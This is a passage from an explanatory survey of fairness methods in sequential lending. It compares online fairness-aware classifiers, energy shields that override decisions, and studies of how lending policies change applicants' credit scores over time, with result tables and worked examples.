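|---|---|---|
| FABBOO | 71.1% | 0.007 |
| FABBOO without class weighting | 64.5% | 0.010 |
| FABBOO correcting only the latest 1,000 cases | 62.0% | 0.052 |
| Relabelling training data in blocks of 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.198 |
| FAHT, a fairness-aware decision tree | 61.3% | 0.063 |
| CSMOTE, class balancing without fairness | 70.2% | 0.135 |

The methods that use only recent cases leave much larger cumulative gaps. The third row is the most informative because it changes only FABBOO's memory. But shortening the memory also made the threshold fluctuate and lowered accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cancelling old unfairness.

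FABBOO's result was weaker than its average on the data closest to lending, a set of 21,443 loans in time order. Boosting without any fairness correction had a gap of 0.056 and a balanced accuracy of 68.7%. FABBOO reduced the gap to 0.032 with an accuracy of 66.9%, while FAHT reduced it to 0.003 with an accuracy of 65.6%. FABBOO did better on equal opportunity, where it cut the gap from 0.053 to 0.015 with about the same loss of accuracy.

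When FAHT was used to identify felonies in New York police records, its gap was only 0.0007. But it found just 0.4% of the felonies, so it was giving nearly every case the same label. This is the last pattern in the table of faults, and a lender that tracked only the gap would miss it.

In tests on artificial data where the population changed, FABBOO kept the gap smaller with a window of 500 cases than with windows of 5,000 or more, which still contained people from before the change. The main experiments used a window of 2,000.

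### A smaller gap through fewer approvals

*Online Decision Trees with Fairness* (Zhang and Zhao, 2020) describes FAHT and its successor, 2CFAHT, which both grow a decision tree as cases arrive. An ordinary tree splits on whichever feature best separates the two classes. FAHT multiplies a measure of that separation by how much the split reduces the gap between groups. On the Adult dataset, the ordinary tree split first on capital gains, which favours men, while FAHT split first on age.

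2CFAHT also replaces branches whose accuracy or fairness has deteriorated. Its weight on fairness rises when fairness has worsened more than accuracy and falls when accuracy has worsened more. Unlike λ, this weight responds to recent deterioration, so a large but steady gap does not raise it.

| Tree | Adult: gap and accuracy | Census: gap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.241, 82.2% | 0.066, 93.1% |
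| FAHT | 0.172, 81.6% | 0.036, 93.1% |
| 2CFAHT | 0.112, 85.0% | 0.009, 95.0% |

Predicting the lower income for everyone in the Census data would be right about 94% of the time, so the high accuracies there are weak evidence that a classifier works well. On Adult, 2CFAHT is more accurate than the ordinary tree and has less than half its gap. Its pooled gap of 0.112 over 48,843 people still amounts to a signed total of about 5,400, while FABBOO's gap of 0.0018 on a slightly smaller version of the same data amounts to about 80.

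Zhang and Zhao also count how many women received a positive decision, which helps show where the improvement came from. On Adult, the rate for women rose from 5.0% with the ordinary tree to 6.4% with FAHT. The gaps in the table imply that the rate for men fell from 29.2% to 23.6%, which accounts for most of the change. On Census, the gap shrank by almost half, but the rate fell for both groups, from 1.1% to 0.9% for women and from 7.8% to 4.5% for men.

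### Why these results are hard to compare

Adult appears in most of these experiments, yet the published results do not show which method works best on it.

| Method | Fairness result on Adult | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoTFair | average gap in mean probability of about 0.01 per round | reported as a loss |
| FABBOO | pooled gap in decisions of 0.002 | 76% (balanced) |
| 2CFAHT | pooled gap in decisions of 0.112 | 85% |
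| FFML | ratio of positive rates of 0.91 on the final batch | 61% |

These papers differ in their groups, the order of their cases and their measures of accuracy. None compares a primal-dual method such as LoTFair with a stream learner such as FABBOO on the same stream.

The data are also old and poorly suited to the question. Adult dates from 1996, and its cases have no natural time order. Iosifidis and colleagues shuffled it, which keeps the population stable, so their test cannot show what happens when the population changes abruptly. Zhang and Zhao sorted it by race to simulate change, and noted that suitable datasets are lacking. Only three of the nine datasets used to test FABBOO have a time order, and one of those is artificial.

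In all these tests, the classifier also receives the true label after every decision. A real lender doesn't get labels for the people it rejects, so its results on equal opportunity could be much worse.

In short runs, it is also hard to distinguish sublinear growth in cumulative unfairness from a slow linear rise. After 300 rounds, for example, √T is about 17, and a total that grows by 0.05 per round is 15.

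### Energy shields

A lender that buys its classifier from a supplier may be unable to retrain it or even see its scores, but the lender can still change individual decisions before they take effect. A shield is a program that monitors the sequence of decisions and overrides some of them. Earlier fairness shields intervened only when the decisions were about to break a fairness limit, and then with full force. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a shield that intervenes at random, with a probability that rises with the unfairness accumulated so far.

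That probability comes from an energy function, a bowl-shaped curve that is zero at a chosen gap, the pivot, and higher on either side. For each applicant, the shield

1. computes the pooled gap among all earlier applicants
2. checks whether the classifier's decision would move the gap away from the pivot
3. if so, reverses the decision with the probability given by the energy function.

In the two-group example, the lender approves 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B, a gap of 0.125. Reversing one in nine approvals in A and one in nine rejections in B brings both rates to 44.4%, so the energy function must equal 1/9 when the gap is zero. The pivot can't be zero, because the shield would then stop intervening as soon as the gap closed, and the classifier would reopen it. The lender therefore has to set the pivot at a gap that slightly favours B.

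Cano and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first is that the gap converges to the chosen value in the long run if the groups' approval rates under the classifier stay fixed. The second is that the chance of the gap lying outside a tolerated range during the run shrinks exponentially with the number of applicants. This second guarantee holds only if the classifier's own long-run gap is already within that range. It covers the two-group example with a range of ±0.15, but the bound on the chance falls below 5% only after about 10,500 applicants. A fair lottery would meet the same standard after about 170. Cano and colleagues therefore calculate the exact probabilities for the early part of the run and use the bound only for the rest.

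If the classifier's approval rate drifts, the gap may not converge. For the simpler problem of keeping a single approval rate near 0.5, the average still provably ends up within a fixed interval, whose width depends on how steep the energy function is. With the function 4(x − 0.5)², where x is the average so far, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75. A much steeper function, also from the paper, narrows it to between about 0.43 and 0.57.

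Cano and colleagues compared their shield with two earlier ones on the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets. They trained classifiers in three ways and used two sensitive attributes for each dataset, which gave 18 combinations. Each result covers 500 people. The tolerated gap was 0.15 and the long-run target was 0.075.

| Shield | Average final gap | Average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
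| Energy shield | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| StaticFair | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield ends with the smallest gap, but it intervenes four times as often as the Dynamic shield, which keeps the gap just inside the tolerated range. With two equal groups, approving 40% of people at random over a run of this length would produce an average gap of about 0.035, so the differences between the first two shields are small compared with the gap expected by chance.

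The number of interventions also understates how much utility the shield loses. In the two-group example, the best fair thresholds change exactly as many decisions as the shield, 5.6% in A and 6.9% in B, but only for applicants near break-even. The shield chooses which decisions to change at random, so it rejects some of the safest borrowers in A and accepts some of the riskiest in B. It reduces the lender's utility by 17%, or 0.0156 per applicant, nine times the 0.0017 lost with thresholds. A lender that can see the scores should therefore use them to choose which decisions to change.

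### When decisions change the applicants

The tests so far measure only decisions, so a lender can pass all of them while one group's position gets worse. Suppose it approves half of each group every year. Group A borrowers repay 80% of the time and group B borrowers 50%. A repaid loan adds 10 points to a borrower's credit score, and a default subtracts 20.

| | Average change per borrower | Average change across the group |
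|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 | +2 |
| Group B | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 | −2.5 |

The gap in approval rates is zero every year, so the signed and hard violations are zero and λ never changes. But the difference in average scores grows by 4.5 points a year, or 45 points in ten years if the repayment rates stay the same. Jabbari and Wang credit Liu and colleagues (2018) with showing that repeated use of demographic parity or equal opportunity can widen disparities in this way, sometimes more than maximising profit does.

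One response is to let the algorithm learn how the population reacts. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole population as a state that changes after each choice of classifier. Its algorithm, L-UCBFair, plans over episodes of H rounds without being given the population's responses in advance. It still uses a dual variable, λ, which it updates once per episode and caps at a fixed value. A λ that stays at that cap would be the equivalent of the straight line described earlier.

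Over K episodes, both the regret and the cumulative disparity above the permitted level are of order H²√(d³K), where d is the number of features that describe the population and the classifier together. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows how the population will react. The main assumptions are that the fairness constraint has slack, the current population is fully known, and responses and rewards are linear in the d features.

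The bound is loose. With H = 150 and d = 10, and ignoring constants, its average per round drops below 1 only after 22.5 million episodes. Each episode also begins from a new starting state, but a lender cannot reset its population.

The simulations are more encouraging. Yin and colleagues fitted an artificial population to the Adult data and used each method to approve as many qualified people as possible under demographic parity. A classifier that balanced only the current round's loss and disparity widened the gap between the groups' qualification rates, which increased its violations of parity. L-UCBFair raised the qualification rate in both groups and had a lower average loss over episodes of 150 rounds.

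In a second, fully artificial population, high approval rates brought immediate gains but made people less qualified later. L-UCBFair learned to approve fewer people at first and did better over the episode. It can also constrain the gap in qualification rates directly. An ordinary classifier cannot control that gap within a round, so its λ would keep rising.

### Whether fairness pays for itself later

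The loss in accuracy from the earlier sections may be temporary if approving more people from group B makes later applicants from that group more creditworthy. Jabbari and Wang make the strongest case for this. They sort applicants by whether a loan is expected to earn the lender money and whether it is expected to raise the applicant's score. Some loans lose money now but are likely to raise the applicant's score. A patient lender accepts these early losses and earns the full profit on every loan once the applicants' scores reach the maximum.

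In their simulation, selecting people for expected score growth earned more than maximising immediate profit. The growth policy also had a smaller gap and a higher total utility than two policies with explicit fairness limits. It had no fairness limit of its own, so the result supports lending for score growth more than it supports fairness constraints. The simulation used artificial scores, and the tests on real FICO credit scores covered only a single round.

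The theorems behind this argument need strong assumptions:

- **No profitable harm.** If lending to someone is profitable, their score must not be expected to fall. In the example with gains of 10 points and losses of 20, a score is expected to rise only if the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds. A lender that breaks even at 50% profits from everyone in between while their scores fall.
- **Very few defaults.** In one version, the chance of default among suitable borrowers must be at most β/(N × maximum score), where β is less than group A's initial lead among such borrowers and N is a large constant. For a lead of just over 10 points on a scale up to 100 and N = 10, this is about 1%.
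- **Many loans per update.** The other version allows more defaults but changes a score only after many loans. If a repaid loan adds 3 points and a default takes away 1, a horizon of 100 rounds requires more than 90 loans to each person before every update.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, work out when a fairer lending policy is at least as good for the lender as a less fair one, once each has changed the population it is applied to. The lender uses old data to choose between policies that give different weights to its own loss and to fairness, and each policy changes the population differently.

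When the fairness requirement protects the worst-off group and never lowers anyone's approval rate, whether a low fairness weight is a mistake depends on applicants at the break-even point. If approving these applicants in the disadvantaged group leaves them in a state that costs the lender less than the state they would be in after a rejection, then every fairness weight below some positive level is a mistake, because a higher weight would have been better for one side of the trade-off and no worse for the other.

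In the two-group example, a small step towards fairness can earn the lender more. Lowering group B's threshold by s admits people who lose the lender s/2 on average, a total loss of 0.625s² per applicant from B. If each of these new borrowers also brings a later benefit worth 0.01, that adds 0.0125s per applicant. The benefit exceeds the loss for any reduction below 0.02, and the lender's net gain is largest at 0.01. A lender that lowers the threshold by less than 0.01 therefore earns less and treats group B worse than it would at 0.01. This argument fails if borrowers at break-even are more likely to be harmed by the loan than helped, because the later benefit is then negative.

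A classifier can also meet demographic parity by approving fewer people from group A, as FAHT did. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a fairer policy is then worthwhile only if the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group outweighs its loss on the other. On FICO data, with no cost assigned to rejected applicants, they found that small fairness weights were worse for both sides after deployment. The smallest weight that avoided this was higher when repayments raised scores by more relative to how much defaults lowered them.

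They also warn that when a lender measures its loss by accuracy, its gains may not help applicants. Suppose a lender rejects everyone in a group in which 45% would repay, so it is wrong 45% of the time. If the group's position worsens until only 20% would repay, the same policy becomes more accurate, because it is now wrong only 20% of the time.

In other simulations, enforcing fairness still causes lasting losses. Yin and colleagues trained a second learning method, R-TD3, with and without a fairness term. The fairness term reduced the accumulated disparity but increased the accumulated loss over 150 rounds. SELLF, the fair lender from the section on missing labels, earned about 60% less than an unconstrained lender in a simulation where scores changed after each loan. The size of these losses therefore seems to depend on how loans affect the people who get them and on how long the lender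 can wait.

A lender can look for these effects by recording each group's average scores and repayment rates alongside the gaps. It cannot use these records to separate the effect of its own loans from that of the wider economy, and the repayment rates cover only the people it approved. Yin and colleagues point out that nobody can truly validate such a policy without deploying it on a real population, and that it may be hard to justify early unfairness to the people who bear it.
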